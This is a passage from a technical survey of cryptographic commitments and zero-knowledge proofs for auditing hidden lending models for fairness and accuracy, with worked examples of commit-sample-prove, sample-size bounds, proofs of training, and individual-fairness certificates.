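Clients should take the commitment from that record, never from the lender's own letter. Whoever runs the record could show different versions to different people, so outside parties should keep copies and compare them. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. Uddin and colleagues propose a registry of proofs for bank supervisors, but no such registry exists yet.

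The timestamp lets others confirm that the commitment came before the audit data. The record should also list the models that failed, so that the lender can't secretly repeat the audit with different models until one passes.

### When the model changes

Retraining changes the weights, so the lender needs a new commitment, and the old audit doesn't apply to the retrained model. Changing the pass mark has the same effect if the commitment covers it. A hash doesn't show how large the change was.

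To test the effect of retraining, Uddin and colleagues trained two versions of their mortgage model on different random splits of the same data and made a proof for each. Each proof passed with its own version's verification key, but the first version's proof failed with the second version's key. A lender therefore can't present last year's proof as evidence about this year's model if the verifier uses the current key.

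While a new version is under audit, the lender can keep using the old model for decisions. Old proofs remain valid for the old model, and any new proof the lender makes with it is also valid. A lender that preferred a retired model could go on using it, and clients would notice only if they checked the dates in the record. The auditor also needs to be able to end an entry early, for instance after discovering a fault.

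This works for a scoring model that changes once or twice a year, but poorly for one that learns from every new application, because each update would need another audit. The provider could instead prove that every update followed a declared training procedure, using methods like those of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. However, a model trained as declared can still become unfair.

### If the cryptography weakens

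Any commitment shorter than the model has many possible openings, so it binds the lender only under the assumption that nobody can find a second one. A disputed loan may reach court years after the decision, so that assumption may have to hold for much longer than the model is in use.

If it fails, the lender could open an old commitment with a more flattering model than the one it committed to. A proof from before the failure is still good evidence, since the lender couldn't have cheated at the time, but its date has to be reliable. The date may depend on a digital signature that has also become forgeable, which is another reason to keep several independent copies of the record. Authentication codes are less vulnerable to this, because the prover has to answer during the session and gains nothing from a method discovered later.

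The proof system can fail even if the commitment remains secure. A lender that commits to its model with a hash and generates proofs with a KZG-based system relies on both. If KZG were broken, the lender could forge proofs about the model, even though the hash would still prevent it from substituting another one.

This has recently become a more practical concern. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their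 own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

An auditor can't tell from the announcement whether it concerns anything used in a particular audit. The NIST standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, so adopting them could protect the signatures on the public record but wouldn't replace a KZG commitment or the proofs built on it. Regardless of the new findings, a large quantum computer could break KZG and IPA, but no known quantum attack would defeat a good hash function with a long enough output.

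New attacks can weaken newer schemes too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

A provider can prepare for a cryptographic scheme failing by recording which algorithms each commitment, proof and signature depends on, and by publishing a second commitment of a different kind from the start. If one kind later failed, a court could ask the provider to open the other. The provider can also move to a new scheme by committing again and proving that both commitments contain the same model. It has to do this before the old scheme fails, because afterwards it could make the old commitment match any model.

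## Drawing the audit data after the commitment

The lender can't change its model after publishing the commitment, but if it knew the audit set while building the model, it could have built the model to pass on that set. A sound proof shows that the committed model meets the standard on the inputs named in the public statement, but provides no evidence about how the model treats anyone else.

A small approval gap in a random sample normally suggests a small gap overall, but not if the lender chose the model to suit the sample. A lender that knows which 200 applicants will be tested can fit a flexible enough model to show a small gap among them while leaving a large gap among everyone else.

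Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women want loans, and the lender shows the auditor a model that approves 60% of the men and 48% of the women. To widen the gap, the lender could approve the 400 refused men and refuse the 480 approved women, 880 people in all. If it has to keep its decisions the same only for the people in the audit set, it can add

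(N − B) / s

to the gap, where N is the number of decisions worth changing, B is the size of the audit set and s is the size of each group. With an audit set of 200, that is (880 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.68, so the gap could grow from 0.12 to 0.80. This is the lender's result even if the auditor picks the 200 people whose decisions matter most.

Verma and colleagues consider a company that swaps models after the audit. A commitment prevents the swap, but a lender that knows the audit set in advance has the same freedom when it chooses which model to commit to. The formula assumes the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the researchers found less freedom than the formula gives. Larger audit sets reduced it further but didn't eliminate it.

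### Passing the audit and failing everywhere else

Luck and colleagues showed that a provider can exploit a known audit set while following every step the auditor checks. They forged the training data to suit the audit set and then trained the model correctly, so a proof of correct training would still have been valid. In one test, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right in fewer than 30% of new cases from the same source. In fairness tests on three datasets, the gap between the sexes was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 elsewhere. A gap of 1 means everyone of one sex gets the favourable decision and nobody of the other does.

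Most of these results concern decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and can easily single out individuals. The effect was smaller in a preliminary test of neural networks on employment data, where average accuracy was 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data. A provider that knew only a small fraction of the audit set in advance could still distort the results.

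Luck and colleagues tried two standard tests that an auditor might use to check whether the training data and the audit data come from the same source. One compares averages, and the other compares how widely the values are spread. Neither detected the forged data, which resembled the audit set more closely than honest training data did. The researchers doubt that other statistical tests would do better, but they haven't ruled it out.

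Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six of them at least partly exposed. Three of the six let the provider choose the data the certificate is based on. The other three certify accuracy without specifying when the provider first sees the test data, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which any provider could study beforehand. One of the six, P2NIA, has no cryptographic proof that the provider's answers come from its model, so a provider could alter them. The reviewers don't consider the cryptography in the other five broken, but it certifies less than a reader might assume. Two of the reviewers had worked on schemes in the study. Nicolas Papernot had helped design two of the exposed schemes, and Olive Franzese-McLaughlin had helped design one of those that held up.

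### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy is to change the order of events. Luck and colleagues call it commit-sample-prove:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population it cares about and sends it to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on that sample.

The lender can still build a model that treats 200 particular people well, but it has to choose them before it learns whom the auditor will draw.

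*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) used this order earlier, for a customer who wants to check a model's accuracy before paying for it. The customer also commits to the test set by publishing its hash before revealing it. In an audit, this would stop the auditor from replacing the sample after seeing how the model performed. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) generates the test data through commitments and coin tossing, so that neither side can manipulate the data.

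The 2022 design enforces the procedure with deposits from both sides. A provider whose model misses the target forfeits twice the cost of the test data. The provider also has to stake a much larger sum for each model, which makes it expensive to enter many models under different names. However, the provider may withdraw after seeing the test set. In a fairness audit, a lender could run the model privately on the test set, see that it fails and withdraw without a failure on its record. The auditor should therefore record a withdrawal as a failure, and draw a new sample if the lender returns.

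### What the theorem guarantees

No finite sample can distinguish a model that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 5.01% of the time. Luck and colleagues therefore use two standards: the one the auditor wants and a slightly looser one. They define two rates in terms of these standards:

- The false-fail rate is the chance that a model which meets the wanted standard in the population fails on a random sample.
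- The false-pass rate is the chance that a model which misses even the looser standard passes.

They prove that if the auditor can put a limit on both rates for every possible model, the limits hold for the whole protocol. An honest lender with a good model fails no more often than the false-fail rate. However it tries to cheat, a lender whose model misses the looser standard passes no more often than the false-pass rate plus the very small chance of forging a proof. The limits have to cover every model because the auditor doesn't know which one the lender has committed to.

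A commitment shorter than the model has many possible openings, so a lender could in principle wait for the sample and then search for an opening that passes the audit. Luck and colleagues show that any method of passing this way could also be used to find two openings of the same commitment, which a binding commitment makes infeasible.

### How much data an accuracy audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants the lender's model to be wrong about at most 5% of applicants. The auditor allows a margin, δ, and passes the model if its error rate in the sample is at most 5% + δ. If the model passes, the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is at most 5% + 2δ. For a sample of n applicants, the false-pass and false-fail rates are each at most

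2 · exp(−2nδ²).

This limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

With 10,000 applicants and a margin of 0.02, nδ² is 4, so the limit is 2 · exp(−8), or about 0.0007. If the model makes at most 700 mistakes, it passes, and the auditor can conclude that its true error rate is at most 9%. To halve the margin to 0.01 at the same risk, the auditor needs 40,000 applicants. The model then passes if it makes at most 2,400 mistakes, which lets the auditor conclude that its true error rate is at most 7%.

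Models with true error rates between the two standards may pass or fail. In the smaller audit, for example, neither the lender nor the auditor is protected against an unwanted result if the model is wrong 8% of the time. Luck and colleagues set the pass mark to protect honest lenders, but a more cautious auditor could allow fewer mistakes. If the auditor passed only models with at most 300 mistakes in 10,000, it could be confident that a passing model met the 5% standard itself. But a model with a true error rate of 4%, which also meets the standard, would almost always fail.

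Hoeffding's inequality also requires a larger sample than necessary for models that make few mistakes, because it has to hold for any error rate. A related bound that takes the low error rate into account gives the same protection with about 2,800 applicants instead of 10,000. When labels are expensive, the auditor should use this tighter bound.

These figures all apply to a single attempt. If the lender could privately submit 1,000 bad models, each with a 0.0007 chance of passing against a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 50%. The public record therefore has to list failed models too.

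### Why fairness needs more data

A fairness audit compares approval rates in two groups, and the smaller group limits its precision. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 500 of them. Allowing an error probability of 0.001, the auditor then knows the minority's approval rate only to within

√(ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.087,

or nearly 9 percentage points either way. The sharper calculation doesn't help here, because for approval rates near one half it gives almost the same margin.

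Uncertainty about the other group adds to this. For demographic parity, Luck and colleagues pass a model if its gap in the sample is at most the tolerance plus 2δ, and guarantee a true gap of at most the tolerance plus 4δ. Each error rate is at most 4 · exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group in the sample. With 500 applicants in the smaller group and each error rate limited to 0.001, δ is about 0.091. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass any model with a sample gap of up to 0.23, and could guarantee only that the true gap was below 0.42.

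A stricter pass mark can't fix this audit. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.05, the auditor would have to subtract 0.18 from the tolerance, and even a model with no gap in the sample would fail.

The following table shows roughly how many members of a group the auditor needs to estimate that group's approval rate to a given precision. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calculates the first figure, 184 people for an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

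| Margin either way | Members needed at 95% confidence | Members needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 184 | 380 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,520 |
| 2 points | 4,611 | 9,501 |
| 1 point | 18,444 | 38,005 |

With purely random sampling, the auditor would have to draw 20 times as many people to find that many members of a 5% minority. Sampling each group separately takes fewer draws. Demographic parity compares rates within groups, so drawing extra minority applicants doesn't bias the result as long as the auditor chooses at random within each group. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the size of a parity audit by the number of people from each group, and treats the total as secondary.

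Separate sampling doesn't help if the group itself is tiny, as when an auditor wants to examine older women from one minority. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a few cases may never be conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time, so even that result would miss the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance.

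### The cost of fresh data

Demographic parity is relatively easy to audit because the auditor needs only each applicant's data and group. Auditing accuracy also requires the right answer, which for a loan is whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender learns that only about people it approved, and may have to wait years, by which time it may have replaced the model.

Somebody has to lend to refused applicants to find out whether they would repay. Suppose the lender would refuse 4,600 of 10,000 sampled applicants. If one in five of those would default, lending to all of them for the audit would cause 920 defaults. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) include such losses in the cost of an audit and look for ways to reduce them in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*. One of their methods selects people by group, so that the audit doesn't pay for more outcomes in a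 group once it has enough data. In tests on real datasets about income and law students, their methods cost around 50% less than simpler approaches. Neither dataset contains loans, so the saving for a lender could be different.

The auditor can usually use a sample only once, because the lender has to see the inputs to run its model on them and could then fit its next model to them. Adding new cases to an old sample doesn't solve this, since partial knowledge was enough in Luck and colleagues' experiments, so the auditor should calculate the result from the new cases alone. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* concludes that regulators must not rely on a public dataset, because platforms could easily fool them.

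An auditor could spread the cost of a sample by using it to audit several lenders, as long as all of them commit before any of them sees it. Luck and colleagues suggest two other ways to avoid collecting a new sample each time. The auditor can keep its data secret even during the audit, by running a joint computation in which neither side sees the other's inputs, or it can audit the decisions real clients receive.

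### Whom the sample represents

The theorem applies to the population from which the auditor draws, so whoever defines that population strongly influences the result. Suppose a model has no approval gap between men and women in cities but a gap of 0.20 in the countryside, and that men are as likely as women to live in the countryside. If 10% of the auditor's population is rural, the overall gap is 0.02 and the model passes with a tolerance of 0.05. If half of the lender's actual applicants are rural, the gap among them is 0.10.

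New York City's hiring law shows how the choice of data can undermine an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits that employers and vendors published under the law. Auditors may pool data from different employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When there isn't enough historical data, auditors may use "test data", which the law barely defines. One audit used applicant scores generated by a random-number function, so it didn't measure the tool's effect on real applicants.

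The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to. In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the reported impact ratios. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could fall below the four-fifths threshold. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% could fall below it. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest minorities often have no result.

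A lender could exploit this freedom even under commit-sample-prove. If it supplies the list of past applicants that the auditor samples from, it can remove unfavorable cases or fit its model to everyone on the list. The auditor needs a list from another source, or at least a way to check that the lender's list is complete, and the lender must not know the list well enough to fit the model to it. People who apply after the commitment are therefore a better choice than past applicants.

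Even a well-chosen population can change after the audit. If the lender opens rural branches, its approval gap can grow from 0.02 to 0.10 without any change to the model, and the proof about the old population remains valid. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* criticises certificates based on a fixed dataset for this reason. The auditor can give the certificate an expiry date and repeat the audit, but each repetition needs a new sample. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 reports from New York's yearly audits seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's report.

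### Differentially private training

Commit-sample-prove works for properties that an auditor can measure on new people, and privacy isn't one of them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Providers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. Confidential-DPproof, one of the exposed schemes in Luck and colleagues' survey, lets a provider prove in zero knowledge that it carried out this noisy training correctly on committed data.

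An auditor can use data from new applicants to test whether the model treats men and women alike. Measuring how much the model reveals about the people in its training data requires the training data itself, which the provider chooses and the auditor can't replace with its own sample.

The privacy guarantee also assumes that each person's information appears in only one record, so it is weaker for someone who appears in several. A proof of correct training doesn't rule out such repetition, and Luck and colleagues showed that a provider could use it to make the model far less private than its certificate claims, without knowing anything about the audit. Manipulated training data is a problem for proofs of training more generally, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their own system doesn't protect against it.

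An auditor could instead test the model directly by trying to work out from its answers who was in the training data. Luck and colleagues note that such tests often take a lot of computation. A successful attempt proves that the model leaks, but a failed one may only mean that the auditor's method was too weak.

Luck and colleagues sketch another solution, in which each person signs their own record with a personal cryptographic key. The provider would then prove, without revealing the records, that each one carries a valid signature from a different person. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses a related idea to prove that a language model's answers derive from an authorised dataset, but its signature covers a description of the dataset, not each person's record. Nobody has yet shown that having each person sign their record is efficient or that it withstands other kinds of forged data. An independent party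 would also have to issue the keys, because a provider that could create them could invent any number of people.

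## Proving that a hidden model is fair

A circuit can't check whether a model is "fair" until someone defines the word. After committing to its model, the lender has to prove a more exact statement, and researchers have built proof systems for four kinds:

- On a given audit set, the committed model's approval rates for two groups differ by at most a set amount.
- The lender trained the committed model by a declared procedure on committed data.
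- A number calculated from the committed weights and public statistics limits the gap between two groups.
- For one applicant, the committed model gives the same decision to everyone sufficiently similar, whatever their sex or race.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another.

### Predictions on an audit set

A commit-sample-prove audit needs a proof about the model's predictions. The public statement contains the commitment, the sample and the tolerance. The circuit checks that the secret weights match the commitment, runs the model on every applicant in the sample, counts the approvals in each group and compares the totals.

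Because circuits work on integers, the comparison avoids division. If the model approves a₁ of n₁ men and a₀ of n₀ women, the circuit checks that

|a₁ · n₀ − a₀ · n₁| ≤ ε · n₁ · n₀.

In the earlier example, the model approved 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. The left side is 6,000 − 4,800 = 1,200, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the right side is 500, so the lender can't produce a valid proof. If the model had approved 55 women, both sides would be 500 and the model would pass. The auditor wouldn't learn which applicants the model had approved.

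AudiFair, the system built by Masserova and colleagues, combines such a proof with the joint coin toss mentioned earlier. Suppose the two sides in a standard coin toss need a random number from 0 to 999. The auditor picks 802 and publishes a commitment to it. The lender replies with 417, and the auditor then opens its commitment. The numbers add up to 1,219, and the result is the remainder after dividing by 1,000, which is 219. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one of them chose at random. The auditor could still refuse to open its commitment if it disliked the result, so the rules must treat refusal as a breach.

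The two sides must toss the coin only after the lender has committed to its model. They can then use the result to seed a random number generator that selects or generates the test cases.

AudiFair's main test used an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With 100 trees of depth 3 and 10,000 samples with 10 features each, generating the proof took 42 seconds and checking it took 2 seconds. Proving therefore took about 4 milliseconds per sample, for a model that makes up to 300 yes-or-no comparisons on each one. Masserova and colleagues also tested single decision trees and neural networks. The audit can finish before the model is deployed and doesn't involve real clients, unlike the one in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*.

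The weakness of this approach is that the proof covers only the sample. Suppose the 10,000 samples were applicants, half of them men and half women. With Luck and colleagues' bound and each error rate limited to 0.001, an auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass sample gaps of up to about 0.11 and could guarantee only that the true gap was below about 0.17. Halving the amounts by which these two figures exceed the tolerance would take 40,000 applicants. If the proving time grew in proportion, it would still be under three minutes, so for a model of this size, finding enough applicants is harder than producing the proof.

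An earlier and more general system comes from South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The provider converts its model to ONNX, a common file format for models, and the EZKL toolkit turns it into a circuit with one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
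2. Someone selects the test data, and the provider runs the model on it in the ordinary way.
3. For each test case, the provider proves that the model with a particular weight hash produced the output.
4. The provider packages the proofs and publishes them.

How the proofs are packaged determines how much outsiders learn. The simplest option is to publish every proof with its output. Anyone can then calculate the approval gap and look for problems the audit wasn't designed to find. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. But a competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model.

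The provider can instead make one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the final figure. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the figure. Outsiders also can't break the result down in new ways. An auditor who wants to compare older women with younger ones, for instance, has to ask before the provider makes the proof.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on models including linear regression, random forests, image classifiers and a small language model. For a test on handwritten digits, the full set of proofs took less than 100 megabytes. For an image generator, they proved only the part that turns an internal code into a picture, because the other part draws random numbers. The language model needed a separate proof for each token, but the provider could generate the whole text first and then make the proofs in parallel.

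### Training

An auditor may also want to know how a company trained its model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) explains that health insurers in the United States, for example, may base premiums only on location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependants. Testing the finished model's predictions doesn't show what data the insurer trained it on, but the insurer can show this by committing to its training data and proving that a declared procedure produced the committed weights from that data.

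A provider can make fairness part of the training procedure it declares. Confidential-PROFITT (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) does this for decision trees. A training program builds a tree by choosing one yes-or-no question at a time. In lending, for example, it normally chooses the question that best separates borrowers who repay from those who don't. The provider proves that each choice also met a fairness constraint.

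Suppose a simple constraint allows the shares of men and women who answer yes to a question to differ by at most 0.10. At one point in the tree there are 100 men and 100 women. If the question is whether income is at least 4, 70 men and 40 women answer yes, a difference of 0.30. If it is whether the applicant has been in the job for two years, 55 men and 50 women answer yes, a difference of 0.05. The program must use the job question even if income predicts repayment better. The circuit can count the answers in the committed training data and check the constraint without revealing the question.

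A tree can exceed a limit that each of its questions meets. Suppose the lender approves only people who answer yes to three questions in a row, and that each time all the men answer yes but only 90% of the remaining women do. Every question meets the limit, but the tree approves 100% of the men and 72.9% of the women. An auditor who cares about the final approval rates should therefore measure them too.

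A proof of training doesn't always have to repeat the training. *ZKBoost* (2026) includes a method for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The provider supplies the finished forest as secret data. The circuit runs the training records through each tree and checks which end point, or leaf, each record reaches. It then counts the records, checks that the values in the leaves match the counts, and checks the question at each branch against the score that the training method uses to choose questions. This shows that the forest was trained correctly, but not that it is fair, which depends on the data and the training method.

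Neural networks are harder, because training changes the weights in many small steps. With ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the provider proves each step. An outsider can then send the provider an audit function, meaning any calculation on the training data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof. The function could measure the approval gap among the people in the training data or count how many are women. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' own examples include checking for copyrighted material and for censorship by a recommender system.

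Rounding is a particular difficulty here. Suppose the system stores numbers as multiples of 1/4096, and a training step should change a weight by 0.00015, or 0.61 of the smallest unit. If the system always rounds down, the weight doesn't change, and thousands of such steps can have no effect. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest unit instead, which improved accuracy by up to 11% in the researchers' tests.

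More precise numbers made the proofs slower to produce. For the image classifier MobileNet v2, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with numbers in units of 1/4096 and 328.3 seconds with units of 1/32768. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds in both cases. At 47.5 seconds per image, proving one training pass through 1,000 images would take about 13 hours of computation, although the provider could make the proofs in parallel once training had finished. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit can cost as little as $108 in cloud computing for an image classifier and $10 for a small film recommender.

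Policharla and colleagues used a different proof system for logistic regression, a simple model common in credit scoring. They proved that a model had been trained on a 4-gigabyte dataset. Producing the proof took about 4,000 times as long as the training, so one minute of training would need almost three days of proving. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the data. The method can also prove statistics about the training data, for example, that it represents both sexes adequately.

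All these systems have the weakness that correct training on bad data produces a bad model. If the lender's staff used to refuse women unfairly, a model trained to imitate their decisions will probably do the same. Removing sex from the data may not help, because facts such as household income, age and location are often good proxies for it, as Policharla notes. A dishonest lender can also forge the data, and Luck and colleagues list Confidential-PROFITT among the schemes exposed to this.

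### The weights alone

Both kinds of proof described so far depend on a dataset. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *FAIRZK* by calculating a limit on the gap directly from the model's weights. The auditor doesn't test the model on particular people, so the lender has no test set to learn in advance.

Their simplest case is logistic regression. The model multiplies each feature of an applicant, such as income, by a weight and adds up the results to get a sum z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The lender proves the value of a bound on the difference between the two groups' average scores:

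L · |⟨w, δ⟩| + 2L · ⟨|w|, Δ⟩

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w is the list of weights, and |w| is the same list without minus signs.
- δ is the list of differences between the two groups' averages, one for each feature.
- Δ is the list of the largest distances between any person and the average of that person's group, again one for each feature.
- ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results.
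- L is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25.

The first term covers the difference between the groups' average sums, which is exactly ⟨w, δ⟩. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so this difference can change the score by at most a quarter as much. The second term is needed because a group's average score can differ from the score of its average member. Nobody's sum is further than ⟨|w|, Δ⟩ from their group's average, so this can shift each group's average score by at most L · ⟨|w|, Δ⟩, and the second term counts that shift once for each of the two groups.

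Suppose a model has weights 0.5 and −0.2, the groups' averages differ by 0.1 and 0.3 on the two features, and everyone is within 1 of their group's average on each. Then ⟨w, δ⟩ is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, and the first term is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The second term is 2 × 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35. The bound is 0.3525, and more than 99% of it comes from the spread within the groups.

The spread term would stay at 0.35 even if the two groups were identical. To lower the bound to 0.05, the lender would need a model whose sums never differ from the group average by more than 0.1. Such a model would give everyone in a group almost the same score, so it would be of little use for deciding who gets a loan.

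Part of the problem is that the bound leaves out cancellation: when the spread is small, the effects of people above and below their group's average mostly cancel. Accounting for the sigmoid's curvature reduces the spread term in this example from 0.35 to about 0.047, but the advantage disappears when the spread is large.

For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues apply a similar bound to one layer after another, which requires each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Calculating the norm inside a circuit is slow, so the lender calculates it outside and proves that the answer is right. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weights. To stop a dishonest lender from leaving out that eigenvalue or listing another twice, the circuit requires a full set of eigenvalues whose associated directions are all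 perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on the largest matrices tested, this approach was 1,045 times as fast as a general-purpose method.

On a laptop, proving that a logistic regression model for the Adult dataset of people's incomes is fair took 3 milliseconds. Proving the model's predictions for the whole dataset took 5.4 seconds. For a neural network with 47 million weights, the fairness proof took 343 seconds to make and 15.8 seconds to check, and its size was 1,175 megabytes.

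#### How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues calculated the bound for 18 models trained on data about incomes, German credit applicants and criminal defendants. The true gaps were all below 0.25. The bounds ranged from 1.17 to 2,021.59, although a gap can never exceed 1.

| Data and model | True gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression without fairness measures | 0.192 | 10.32 |
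| Adult, fairest logistic regression | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| German credit, neural network without fairness measures | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |
| Criminal defendants, fairest neural network | 0.000 | 9.95 |

None of these bounds rules out a gap of any size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose and call finding tight ones an open problem. They suggest using a bound as a relative score, either adjusted for network size or compared with the scores of public models of the same design.

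Within each set of three models, a lower score went with a smaller gap, but the size of the change in score could be misleading. Two neural networks for the Adult data had gaps of 0.095 and 0.007, yet their scores were close, at 56.99 and 54.79. One of the researchers' methods for making the models fairer also limits the size of the weights, which lowers the score directly.

#### Average scores and actual decisions

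Zhang and colleagues define the gap in terms of decisions, but their proof of the bound uses average sigmoid scores. The gap in decisions can be very different from the gap in average scores. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average scores differ by 0.02, but a lender with a cutoff of 0.5 approves all the men and none of the women.

A lender could exploit this by shrinking the weights. Suppose it approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5, which means a sum of at least 0. Dividing both weights in the example by 10 gives 0.05 and −0.02. Every sum shrinks to a tenth of what it was but keeps its sign, so all the decisions stay the same. The bound drops from 0.3525 to 0.03525, and the model now meets a tolerance of 0.05.

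The same trick works on the last layer of a neural network, apart from rounding errors. Adjusting the score for the network's size doesn't prevent it. An auditor would at least have to fix the scale of the weights before comparing scores. Even then, a bound on average scores wouldn't limit the gap in approvals.

The choice of public statistics also matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from a census, but people who apply for loans may differ from the general population. Alternatively, a third party can calculate the statistics from a private dataset and prove that it did so correctly, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult data. Because Δ depends on the most extreme person, one badly recorded value can make the bound enormous. The mortgage applicant whose loan-to-value ratio was 2,900 standard deviations from the average would have had this effect.

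### One applicant

A refused applicant may care less about approval rates than about whether a similar applicant of the other sex would have got the loan. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike apart from protected attributes, such as sex or race, get the same decision. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate of individual fairness along with the decision.

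The certificate is a distance, ε. It guarantees that the model gives the same decision to anyone whose unprotected features are within ε of the applicant's, whatever their protected attributes. Calculating ε is a form of robustness testing, which measures how far an input can change before the output does. FairProof sets the protected attributes to each possible combination of values, finds the distance to the nearest change of decision for each, and reports the smallest distance. With two sexes and three categories of race, this takes six calculations.

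Suppose the toy lender adds 1 point to the score of every man. A woman with an income of 4 and 3 years in the job scores 18, 2 points short of the pass mark of 20, so she is refused. Her distance to the nearest approved combination of income and years is 2/√(3² + 2²) ≈ 0.55. A man with the same income and years would score 19, 1 point short, and his distance would be 0.28. Her certificate is the smaller of the two distances, 0.28. If men got 2 extra points, the man would score 20 and be approved, so she couldn't get a certificate for any distance.

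#### Searching the regions of a neural network

In the toy model, a single straight line separates approvals from refusals. FairProof works on neural networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a flat-walled region of possible applicants, called a polytope. Inside each polytope, the network applies one fixed set of weights, as the toy model does.

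A network with 10 hidden units can have up to 1,024 patterns, and one with 30 can have more than a billion, so checking every region quickly becomes impossible. FairProof instead uses an existing algorithm called GeoCert, which searches outwards from the applicant:

1. It calculates the distance from the applicant to each wall of the region the applicant is in.
2. It takes the nearest wall that it hasn't yet examined.
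3. If the decision changes at that wall, it stops and reports the distance.
4. Otherwise, it adds the walls of the region on the other side to its list and returns to step 2.

The exact distance to a wall is hard to prove in zero knowledge, because a wall has edges and the nearest point may lie on one of them. FairProof therefore extends each wall into an infinite plane and measures the distance to that, which takes only simple arithmetic. The plane contains the wall, so it can't be further away, and the certificate is a lower bound on the true distance. The approximation can make a lender look less fair than it is, but never fairer.

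The proof only has to cover the regions that the search visited. Some of the work is the same for all applicants, so the lender can do it in advance. On the German credit data, generating a certificate took about 1.17 minutes on average on one processor without parallel computing, and each certificate was 43.5 kilobytes. At that rate, certificates for 10,000 applicants would take about eight days of computation. Yadav and colleagues treat the commitment as a solved problem and didn't implement it, so a lender would have to add one to show that it uses the same model for everyone.

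#### Larger models

FairProof's main weakness is that it can handle only small networks, with up to around 100 weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PANDA that replaces the search with an approximation. PANDA encloses the curve of each unit's output between two straight lines and carries the resulting limits through the network, layer by layer. If the final limits rule out a different decision, the model is robust around that input.

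The lender chooses the lines outside the circuit and proves only that they are valid. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, the circuit needs to check only the two ends of the relevant interval and the two points where the curve is parallel to the line, rather than every point on the curve. As the network gets larger, the computation grows much more slowly than a search through the network's regions does.

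Zhong and colleagues generated proofs for handwritten-digit recognition networks with 2.9 million weights. On average, this took just under 4 minutes with ReLU units and about 5.5 minutes with S-shaped ones. On a tiny network from FairProof's tests, PANDA generated a proof in about half the time FairProof took, but PANDA's proof was larger and took longer to check.

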